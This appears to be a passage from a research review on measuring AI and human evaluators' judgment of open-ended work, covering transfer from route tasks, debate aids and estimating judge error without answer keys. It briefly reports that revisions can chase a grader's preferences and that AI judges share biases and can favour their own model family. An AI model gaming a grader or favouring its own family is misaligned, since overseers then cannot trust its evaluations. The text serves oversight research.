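Many strengths of open-ended work are hard to measure. An experimenter who removes the best argument from an essay can be sure the original is better only if the rest of the essay stays equally good. The shorter essay may be easier to follow, and then neither version is better in every respect.

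### More effort and later drafts

Comparing early and late drafts avoids the need to damage work artificially, but the later draft may not be better. In the main experiment by Alexander, seven AI models wrote data science projects and revised them twice using comments from an AI grader. The average score rose from 59% to 76%. The first revision raised the score in 105 of 147 runs and lowered it in 18, and the second raised it in 77 and lowered it in 35. Of the revisions that changed the score, 15% in the first round and 31% in the second lowered it.

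These rates are uncertain. About half of the changes were no larger than the differences when a grader marked the same project again. The grader who wrote the comments also marked the revision, so some of the gains may come from following that grader's preferences. In a separate comparison, every model except the writer marked each final version. Projects revised with feedback averaged 73%, compared with 65% for those revised without it. At most one of the six graders had written the comments, so some of the improvement was probably real.

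Extra effort can also produce worse work. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 66% on its first submissions when it had 40 minutes and 60 tool calls (actions such as running a command), but 50% when it had 100 minutes and 140 tool calls for a single submission. The graders differed slightly, because Gemini had marked three of the 21 earlier projects itself, but that explains little of the drop. For a strong writer such as Claude Opus 5.5, the average rose only from 92% to 95% over two revisions, so many pairs of its drafts and revisions would be close to ties.

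If an AI system revises its answers using poor feedback, the last version can be worse than the first, and an experimenter who labels it as the best will have the order backwards. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a system revise answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to respect. The answers ended up worse than they began, and on tests of following instructions they got worse with every round.

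Wrong labels, like mistakes in a reference ranking, can make a good evaluator look less accurate. The experimenter could ask experts to confirm which member of each pair is better, but the labels would then depend on the experts' opinion, as they do when people label pairs of error-free writing.

### Getting the order right and the size wrong

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that an evaluator orders correctly. Gap-size accuracy is how closely the evaluator's reported differences in quality match the true ones. An evaluator that reports every difference as three times its true size still orders every pair correctly, so measuring ranking accuracy won't detect the exaggeration.

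*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) provides an example. A decompiler turns a finished program back into source code, but the result is hard to read because the original names are missing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote such code with descriptive names and comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 and one human volunteer then rated the original and rewritten versions of 20 pieces of code from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. The table shows how much higher each rater scored the rewritten versions on average.

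| Quality rated | Human's gap | AI judge's gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2.55 | 3.55 | 1.4 |
| Structure | 0.60 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| Comments | 3.45 | 3.85 | 1.1 |
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 3.45 | 2.8 |

On overall usefulness, the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the AI judge's gap was 2.8 times the human's. Most of the disagreement was about the original code, which the human rated 3.00 and the AI judge 1.30. Their gaps for names and comments were much closer, so the two may have differed mainly in how much they thought these features contribute to usefulness.

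The correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. If two raters both placed all 20 rewritten versions above all 20 originals, but ranked at random within each group, their correlation would be about 0.75. The observed 0.77 may therefore reflect little more than both raters' ability to tell rewritten code from the originals.

The study also can't establish which rater was more accurate. The volunteer had no experience of this kind of work and, when rating four pairs a second time, gave the same rating only a quarter of the time. Asjad had not planned the comparison in advance and recommends a panel of experienced people. The rewritten code was better only in readability. It passed 75 of 125 tests of whether it still worked, against 77, a difference too small to be meaningful.

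According to *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores can also agree well with a reference overall while ordering answers to the same question poorly. This can happen if the scores reflect how good the answers to each question tend to be. An experimenter should therefore calculate ranking accuracy on pairs of answers to the same question.

The size of an improvement matters when making it takes more work. An editor who knows only that a second draft is better can't tell whether the improvement was worth another month's work. A withheld score can test how well a judge estimates the size of a difference, but a weakened essay usually can't, because nobody knows how much worse it became.

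### Traces and unnatural differences

Weakening a work may leave traces, such as a reference to a missing paragraph, that an evaluator could use to identify the weaker version. Matching the two versions' lengths removes one clue, and *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* describes automatic length checks on rewritten answers. But a careless correction can create a new clue. Chen and colleagues found that RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better member, requires the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, so an evaluator could do well by preferring shorter answers.

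Experimenters can reduce these clues by making half of the pairs by improving a weaker work instead of worsening a better one. They can also ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to guess which version someone has edited. If those guesses identify the weaker version 65% of the time, an evaluator's score of 70% is not much evidence of judgment.

Constructed pairs may also be too easy because the two versions are identical except in one place. An evaluator can find that difference and consider nothing else, whereas two researchers' plans may differ in their questions, methods and measurements. An experimenter could check whether this matters by comparing accuracy on constructed pairs with accuracy on independently written pairs that have the same known gap in quality.

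### An experiment with error-free pairs

The tutoring example could be the basis of a sound experiment. Statisticians would prepare 100 briefs, each describing a programme to test, the pupils available and the school's existing records. Each brief would define the better design as the one that estimates the programme's effect more precisely. For each brief, the statisticians would choose one strong design and three valid but weaker ones, which would need 10%, 30% and 100% more pupils to match the strong design's precision. They would calculate these percentages from past records that the evaluators never see.

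Different writers, assigned at random, would turn each design into a full plan of about the same length. They wouldn't know how the designs ranked or see one another's plans, so no plan would be an edited copy of another. Two writers would separately write up the strong design, which would give a pair with no gap in design quality.

Two other statisticians would then read each plan on its own and look for false statements, contradictions and unmet requirements. They would not count low precision as an error. The experimenter would mix in plans with planted errors to measure how many the checkers miss. If each checker finds 80% of the planted errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 4%. The experimenter would discard any pair in which either plan had an error.

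Evaluators would see the plans in random order, without the writers' names. The briefs would omit the correlations between past and future marks, so nobody could calculate the precision directly. A person would judge only one pair from each brief, because they might remember the strong plan, while an AI model could judge every pair in both orders. Each evaluator would choose the better plan and estimate how many more pupils the other would need.

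The choices would give a discrimination curve, which shows how often an evaluator picks the better plan at each gap size. If an AI model is right 70% of the time, the uncertainty at each gap would be about 9 percentage points either way. The estimates would show how accurately the evaluator judges the size of the gap on the same pairs. An evaluator who said that the weaker plan needed 90% more pupils, when the true figure was 30%, would have ranked the plans correctly but estimated the gap at three times its true size.

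## Whether findings from known-optimum tasks carry over

Writing and checking hundreds of research plans takes months of skilled work, but a computer can produce thousands of pairs of delivery routes, with exactly known gaps in quality, in an afternoon. If evaluators behaved the same way on both kinds of task, researchers could study judgment on routes and apply the results to research plans and essays. Some findings may transfer, meaning that they also hold on another kind of task, while others may not.

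### Three claims about transfer

Suppose one AI model correctly picks the better of two routes 90% of the time and the better of two essays 65% of the time, while another model scores 80% and 60%. The first model is better at both tasks, so a researcher could use routes to choose between the models. But its accuracy on routes is much higher than its accuracy on essays, so the first figure would be a poor estimate of the second. A critique that helps both models judge routes might also mislead them about essays.

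| Claim | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| The same evaluators do best | Many evaluators judge both kinds of task, and those who are more accurate on one are also more accurate on the other |
| The discrimination curve has a similar shape | The same evaluators judge pairs with known gaps on both, and their accuracy rises at a similar rate and levels off at a similar height |
| The same aids help | Evaluators judge both with and without an aid, chance decides who gets it, and it raises accuracy on both |

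Testing whether the same evaluators do best on both tasks takes a lot of evaluators. If accuracy on the two tasks has a correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.45 to 0.85 with 30 evaluators and about −0.1 to 0.95 with seven.

Most existing evidence comes from correctness tasks, where one answer is right and the other wrong. These are a poor stand-in for known-optimum tasks because a wrong answer contains an error to find, while a 115-kilometre route may contain none even if a shorter one exists. Skill at spotting errors might carry over to judging essays even if skill at judging routes does not, or the reverse.

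### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

Comparing any two pieces of work, whether routes or essays, takes some of the same skills. The evaluator has to examine both in full, remember what they are for, and avoid settling on a first impression. Bad habits may also carry over. A judge that mostly picks whichever answer it sees first, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did, would probably do the same with routes. Failure on easy route pairs is therefore a reason to doubt an evaluator's other judgments. Success is less informative, because an evaluator can judge routes correctly using methods that don't work on essays.

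The main reason to doubt that these findings carry over is that an AI model could compute which of two routes is shorter without judging anything. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that research on scalable oversight usually treats all supervised work in a similar way, assuming that a function encodes people's true preferences, that an AI can compute it more easily than people can, and that there is some way to certify its answers. Route length fits this description, but nobody has shown that essay quality does.

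The surface cues also differ. Learning to look for crossings in a travelling-salesman tour doesn't help someone judge research plans, where polished prose is more likely to distract them.

Gaps in quality between real pieces of work may also be smaller than the gaps experimenters choose, so an evaluator could score lower on real work even if its ability transferred perfectly. Suppose an evaluator is right 55% of the time on small gaps and 90% of the time on large ones, whether it is judging routes or research plans. It might score 90% on a route test made of large gaps and 55% on a shortlist of good research plans, where the gaps are small.

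Finally, people dispute the standards for open-ended work, whereas the ranking of two routes by length doesn't depend on taste. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 10,794 pairs of chatbot answers to everyday and creative requests. Users had picked a winner in 78.8% of the pairs. When two other people checked a sample of 50, they found both answers acceptable in over 92%, so most of the losing answers were probably valid but less liked. The researchers then ranked twelve AI models by how well their answers suited readers who wanted detail, and again for readers who wanted brevity. The second ranking was almost the reverse of the first. DeepSeek-R1 fell from first to last, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from last to first.

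### Whether the same evaluators do best

Jia and colleagues also tested seven reward models, which developers train to rate answers by how much people will like them. The models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness, and between 60.0% and 68.7% on the everyday requests.

Some of this narrowing comes from disagreement between users. Jia and colleagues cite agreement rates of 70 to 80% among people who label preferences. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, and every pair is equally contested, each person sides with the more common preference about 85% of the time. If reward models identified the more common preference as often as they answer RewardBench 2 correctly, they would score between 56% and 74%. The observed range is about half as wide, so disagreement probably explains only part of the narrowing. The two tests also differ in format, which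 makes their percentages hard to compare.

The models ranked in a partly similar order on the two tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.74. But that correlation comes almost entirely from three models in one family, Skywork-Reward-V2, which took the top three places on both. Among the other four, the model with the lowest score on RewardBench 2 had the highest score on everyday requests. A correctness test may therefore identify a much better family of evaluators without being able to rank the rest.

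*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests evaluators on writing without obvious errors. Its collection, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, all written by AI models, in genres from poetry to advertising. The researchers first removed texts with serious grammatical mistakes, factual errors or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

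| Type of evaluator | Average accuracy | Range over models and languages |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| General AI models asked to choose | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% |

*Beyond Correctness* contrasts the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models can reach on an earlier version of RewardBench, and concludes that reward models have mainly learned to detect errors. That may be right, but the two figures come from different texts and possibly different models, and one of the four models behind the 52.7% was built for mathematics. A better-controlled test would have the same models judge the same pairs with and without errors.

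The often-quoted 81.8% is one model's score on the English pairs alone, and the same model scored 73.3% in Chinese. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the better English texts averaged 1,450 words and the worse ones 840. A preference for longer texts could therefore have raised some evaluators' scores.

Results varied widely between genres. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of English poems but only 35% of English scripts. These percentages imply only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 of scripts, so each figure could be off by 15 to 20 points. Chance still probably doesn't explain the script results, because 13 of the 14 general models scored below 50% on scripts, and guessing would put about half of them above 50%. The models seem to have judged scripts by similar criteria, which conflicted with the annotators' criteria.

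The 14 models' scores provide a rough check of whether skill transfers within writing. Models that did well in English usually did well in Chinese too, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. The correlation between English poems and English scripts was about −0.2, but with so few pairs, the true relationship could still be moderately positive. Skill at judging writing may therefore carry over between languages more easily than between genres. If skill at judging poems doesn't help with scripts, there is little reason to expect skill at judging routes to help with poems.

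More capable models don't always make better evaluators, even when answers are plainly right or wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses one model's disagreement with another's answer as a sign of error. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, error detection tended to be better when the checking model had a larger capability advantage over the model it checked. There was no clear relationship on MMLU or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

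These studies therefore weakly support the claim that the same evaluators do best. The support is limited to correctness tasks and everyday requests, and to large differences between evaluators. None of the studies had the same evaluators judge both open-ended work and a true known-optimum task.

### How much of a preference people can check or state

Tasks differ in how much they depend on a computable standard. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how far 42 tasks depend on standards that a program can check or that someone can put into words. They used 2.8 million texts from seven fields and records of which ones people had rewarded, for example by accepting a paper or voting for a joke.

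For each task, they built three predictors of what people would reward. The first used only programs, such as a check that new code passes its tests. The second added criteria in words, such as "every inference warranted", which an AI judge applied to each text. The third was a model trained directly on the texts and on people's choices, together with the scores for the criteria. They measured each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it scores a rewarded text above an unrewarded one, so 0.5 is guessing. The articulated share is then

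share = (AUC with programs and stated criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on Reddit short stories, programs and stated criteria together scored 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the programs and criteria captured about 57% of the full model's gain over chance (0.165/0.292). This share was generally at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law. It was between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review, with lower values on some individual tasks. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%.

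Even in mathematics, where proofs are right or wrong, checks of correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted on a question-and-answer site. Their AUC was at most 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for criteria such as a brief, clear argument. This may be because most of the answers were correct, so people chose between them on other grounds. An evaluator that finds every error may therefore still be poor at predicting which valid answer people in a field prefer.

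How easily a preference could be put into words also depended on how people expressed it. Choices by editors and prize juries were the easiest, and popular votes were the hardest. Lists of the best stories showed no gap between stated criteria and the full model. In peer review, stated criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes and 58% of what it could predict about citations. The criteria that predicted prizes agreed only loosely with those that predicted citations (rank correlation 0.47), so an evaluator who is good at picking future prizewinners may be less good at picking papers that others will cite.

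These shares describe only the part of people's preferences that the full model could predict. The rest may be noise, personal taste or quality that the model couldn't detect. Spangher and colleagues removed many misleading signals, such as publication year and venue, and checked that adding criteria and using stronger AI judges didn't close the gap. But they don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, which is what people know but can't put into words.

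When the full model and the stated criteria chose different papers as the likeliest to be cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. For accepted mathematics answers, the ratio was 1.4. An evaluator that applies stated rules carefully could therefore do very well on routes, lose little accuracy on mathematics answers, and much more on research papers. But Spangher and colleagues trained a separate full model for each task, so their results don't show whether one evaluator's skill carries over.

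### Whether the discrimination curve has a similar shape

A discrimination curve can be summarised as

D(δ) = ½ + (c − ½) × F(δ/s)

where F rises from 0 to 1 as the gap δ grows, s sets how wide the gap must be before accuracy improves, and c is the level at which accuracy stops rising. On routes, c should be close to 100%, because anyone can see that a wildly roundabout route is longer. On essays, c may be lower even for an excellent evaluator, because readers with different standards can reject its choice however large the gap seems.

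Researchers can't compare s across tasks without a common unit. GPT-4o did better at picking accepted conference papers than at picking chess moves, but this doesn't show that papers are easier to judge, because nobody knows whether the pairs of papers or the pairs of moves differed more in quality.

One solution is to set the unit by how accurately a group of trained people can judge. Suppose they pick the better option 75% of the time when one route is 8% longer than another, and when one tutoring trial needs 40% more pupils than another to be equally precise. Each of these gaps then counts as one unit. If an AI model needs a 16% gap, or two units, to reach 75% accuracy on routes, and its accuracy curve has a similar shape on trials, it should need two units there too, which is 80% more pupils. Statisticians must have calculated the precision of the trials, because using the trained people's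 own estimates would build their mistakes into the scale.

None of the studies discussed here included such a comparison, so open-ended work provides only hints. The English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench differ by an average of 1.3 points on the four-level scale, more than the step from a competent, predictable text to one suitable for publication. The general AI models were right on about 55% of them. The Chinese pairs differ slightly more, by 1.4 points, and the same models were right on about 52%. Differences in language and annotators may explain the lower figure, but a wide gap in the annotators' ratings clearly wasn't enough to make the models accurate.

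Curves can also differ between evaluators on the same task. On the research ideas of Mule and colleagues, accuracy rose with the gap for a specially trained model but not for GPT-5. Researchers would therefore have to test transfer separately for each evaluator. Accuracy probably rises with the gap on most tasks for any evaluator that responds to quality at all, but there is no good evidence that it rises at the same rate or reaches the same level.

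### Whether debate and critiques help on both

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. In consultancy, one system argues for a single answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone on questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

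*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied programming and logic puzzles in which the judge could see everything. One model proposed an answer, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five combinations of models and had no measurable effect for the other two.

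The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two combinations without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less after a critique. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. These conditions are a plausible explanation, but it rests on only five combinations and needs more testing.

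Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. The critic could point to an input on which the program failed, and the judge could check it. Work that is valid but inferior has no such failing input. On a known-optimum task such as route planning, a critic can still prove that a route is inferior by presenting a shorter one, because the judge only has to add up the legs. A critic of an essay can also write an alternative, but deciding whether it is better requires the same kind of judgment that the evaluator needed help with. Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to work that a program can't check as a hypothesis for further research.

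Critiques could still help with open-ended work by supplying information. For example, a critic might know that an earlier team tried the same method and failed, and a reviewer could confirm this by reading that team's paper. This resembles the hidden-text tasks, where debate helped most in tests by Kenton and colleagues.

Even on factual questions, the effect depends on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Among people who read a debate, the share who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who had a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the percentages imply that 92 people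 read debates, so the final 57.6% may be no better than guessing.

Debate helped AI judges in the same study less consistently. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. These models started with much better knowledge of the topics than the human judges did, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

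Carro and colleagues also tested a small form of transfer, in which people answered a different question on the same topic after a debate on the first. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers describe as a benefit that carries over, but the change was far from statistically significant. If correcting a belief doesn't reliably help with the next question on the same topic, we can't assume that an aid that works on routes will work on research plans.

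Other studies with human judges have had mixed results on how much debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate made people's judgments of claims about COVID-19 more accurate than a single adviser did, and brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. In two studies, *Confirmation bias* found no overall advantage for the forms of assistance it tested over consulting a capable model that could argue for its own answer. Trusting a model works well when the model is usually right, but on open-ended work nobody can look up how often it is right, so an evaluator doesn't know whether trusting it is a good strategy.

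Aids can also change how people feel about their judgments without improving them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelling texts on a subjective task generally reported more confidence and better understanding when they saw an AI model's suggestions, though they worked no faster. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as people without suggestions, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. Without a right answer for each text, we can't tell from their higher confidence whether the labels were better.

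A shared critique may produce agreement in a similar way. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is weak evidence because it covers only one paper, but the four may have agreed because the critique drew their attention to the same points. An organiser who measured success by agreement would still have judged the critique very helpful. On a route task, the experimenter could check whether the agreed answer was correct, but there is no known correct rating for a conference paper.

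### Whether decomposition helps on both

Another aid is to divide a hard judgment into easier ones. This gives an exact answer for routes if each leg is measured correctly, because a route's length is the sum of its legs. But an essay's quality isn't the sum of its paragraphs' quality, since three excellent paragraphs may all make the same point.

Bowkis and colleagues say that when a question in AI safety research is broken into smaller ones, some of these still need judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to the behaviour of another. Decomposition is then useful only if people judge those questions more reliably than the original one, and the researchers say it is unknown how often they do.

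The other problem is combining the answers. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that an AI system is safe. If the evidence in each is independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may multiply the odds by little more than 2. An evaluator could judge every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Success with decomposition on route problems wouldn't test for this error, because the lengths of a route's legs simply add up.

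Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about how such protocols work without testing it in an experiment. It applies most strongly to research judgments that combine a lot of evidence. They consider ordinary writing easier to supervise because people can judge it reliably, but trained and general readers disagree about literary passages, which suggests that this reliability depends on the audience.

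The case for transfer is therefore weakest for aids. Even on tasks that have right answers, a critique's benefit varies with the judge, the critic and the available information, and none of these studies measured an aid's effect on both a true known-optimum task and open-ended work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing aids on questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and on research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training data ends. The experts' answers would include their mistakes, and a published solution may not be the best one. The tutoring trials avoid both problems, because statisticians can calculate which design is more precise. An experimenter could give half of the evaluators a critique of each trial, do the same with pairs of routes, and see whether the critiques improve accuracy on both.

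## Combining the substitutes and estimating evaluator error without an answer key

A foundation that has to rank research plans can't look up the right order, and every substitute for an answer key has gaps. It can still learn something about its evaluators' errors by comparing their verdicts with one another. Other errors don't show up in these comparisons, and the foundation can find them only by combining several substitutes.

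### Inferring accuracy from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate raters' error rates from medical records when nobody may know a patient's true answer to a question. The model assumes that every item has a true label, that each rater has fixed error rates, and that raters' errors on items with the same true label are independent. The algorithm can start by treating the majority vote as the truth and estimating each rater's error rates from it. It then revises the labels, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

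In a simple case, the calculation fits on one line. Suppose three raters choose the better plan from many pairs shown in random order, and rater i is right with probability a_i. If g_ij is the rate at which raters i and j agree, then

2g_ij − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

With three raters, there are three of these equations, which is enough to solve for each rater's accuracy. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then (2a_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

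Raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other as often as raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the raters are usually right or usually wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to AI judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. That is sensible if most judges do better than chance.

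### When raters share errors

Suppose B and C both favour polished writing and are wrong together on 15% of pairs, instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Their actual accuracies stay the same, but they now agree on 80% of pairs, and this extra agreement raises the model's estimates of their accuracies.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
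|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

A, the best rater, now looks like the worst. The model would give B enough weight to outvote A and C together, so the model's verdicts would be right 80% of the time, compared with 83% for a simple majority vote and 90% for A alone.

The mistake would not show up in the data, because the three estimated accuracies reproduce the three agreement rates exactly. A fourth rater would help, since four accuracies would then have to fit six agreement rates, and a poor fit could show that B and C err together. But if all four raters shared the taste for polish equally, the model could fit perfectly even if the estimated accuracies reflected how well each rater detects polish rather than quality.

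AI judges do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

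independent judges. With r = 0.39, nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/r, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, though some of these may be ambiguous sentences on which people also disagreed. The Dawid-Skene model was right on 70.7% of items and the majority vote on 72.0%. On three other sets of questions, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other.

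More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. Yet the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so greater independence doesn't always make up for lower accuracy.

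Statisticians can also build the dependence into the model. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) model how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote alike, and report better results than the classical methods on three datasets. They also prove that methods that assume independence can keep making errors however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance. Their model can discount redundant votes, but it cannot distinguish a mistake that every judge makes from a correct answer that every judge gives.

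### Separating quality, severity and difficulty

Marks raise another problem, because a plan may score badly only because it went to a strict reader. A many-facet Rasch model estimates severity and quality together. For work i, rater r and criterion k, it sets

ln(P(mark c + 1) / P(mark c)) = q_i − s_r − h_k − t_c

where q is the quality of the work, s the rater's severity, h the severity of the criterion, and t the difficulty of moving up from mark c to the next. If a lenient reader is equally likely to give a plan 3 or 4, a reader one unit stricter who gives one of those two marks will choose the 4 only 27% of the time. The raters must mark some of the same work, or the model can't tell strict raters from weak plans. It also measures severity only relative to the other raters, so it can't show that all of them are too lenient.

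The model predicts an average mark for every combination of work, rater and criterion. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) defines residual hardness as the average distance between the marks raters gave and the marks the model predicted. The paper applies this measure to 1,600 summaries of news articles, which eight people and 17 small open-weight AI models had marked for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

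Human and AI estimates of a summary's quality had a correlation of 0.37. Their estimates of how hard a summary was to mark on one criterion had a correlation of only 0.15 and a rank correlation of 0.09. With only the three human experts and the seven larger AI judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness. Dropping the smaller AI judges alone had raised the rank correlation for quality only to 0.41, so most of the rise came from limiting the human judges to experts.

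AI judges can rank work much as experts do even if different cases are hard for them than for the experts. Factual consistency was often hard for the AI judges to assess but not for people, while the reverse was true of coherence. A foundation that requested extra review only for the plans its experts found hard to judge would miss many of the plans that are hard for the AI judges.

The 0.09 probably understates the overlap. Each human estimate of hardness rests on a few marks, so much of it is noise. The model also gives each summary a single quality value for all four criteria. If every rater gave a summary 5 for fluency and 2 for coherence, the model would fit those marks poorly and assign the summary high hardness, even though the raters agreed completely. Cong and colleagues warn that residual hardness may reflect structure that the model leaves out.

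### Consistency checks

An organiser can also look for verdicts that can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, with systems whose individual decisions people couldn't verify. Each check uses related questions whose true answers must satisfy a known condition. For example, a team's chance of surviving the group stage can't be lower than its chance of winning the tournament. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which.

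"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, on positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the engine's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. A search designed to provoke failures found up to nine times as many. The older language models in the study did worse. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, and GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more willing to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

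Showing a judge each pair of plans in both orders gives a lower bound on its error rate. If it picks plan A when A comes first and plan B when B comes first, at least one verdict is wrong, and both are wrong if neither plan is better. A judge that reverses on 20% of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 10% of its verdicts. Its error rate could be much higher, because it could pick the same wrong plan in both orders on every other pair. Similarly, if changing an irrelevant detail, such as the font or the applicant's name, changes the winner, the judge has made a mistake.

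Researchers have built these checks into procedures for screening judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to a judge's instructions, and compares the judge with people only if its measurements stay stable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer sequence of checks to choose judges for an AI system that coaches dental hygiene students. The researchers look for missing or constant scores, compare candidate judges with two commercial models, test for favouritism towards a judge's own model family, and check whether the final choice depends on the judge.

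The screening found practical faults, including truncated answers. But a candidate passed the comparison if its agreement with the commercial models was statistically indistinguishable from their agreement with each other, and passing is easier with less data. DeShong and colleagues proposed a last stage but have not carried it out. In it, experts would grade the answers independently, which could expose a bias that the judges share.

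### Disagreement between models

Two models that give opposite answers to the same factual question can't both be right, so disagreement can flag likely errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* measures the probability a second model assigns to each word of the first model's answer. If the first model confidently writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second may give "1942" a low probability, exposing the mistake.

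On MMLU, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. It was less useful on factual questions from TriviaQA, where the first model's uncertainty sometimes worked better. All these questions had known answers. On a research plan, the second model's surprise might mean only that the idea is unusual, so an organiser who rejected surprising plans could lose the most original ones. The measure also misses mistakes that both models have learned, because they don't surprise the second model.

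### Four evaluators on 82 open problems

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. Seven AI models each submitted a solution to every problem. Four of these models then independently judged whether each submission solved its problem, without a reference answer. The table shows how many of the 82 submissions each evaluator accepted as complete solutions.

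| Solver | GPT-5.6 Sol as evaluator | Kimi K3 as evaluator | GLM-5.3 as evaluator | Qwen3.8-Max as evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
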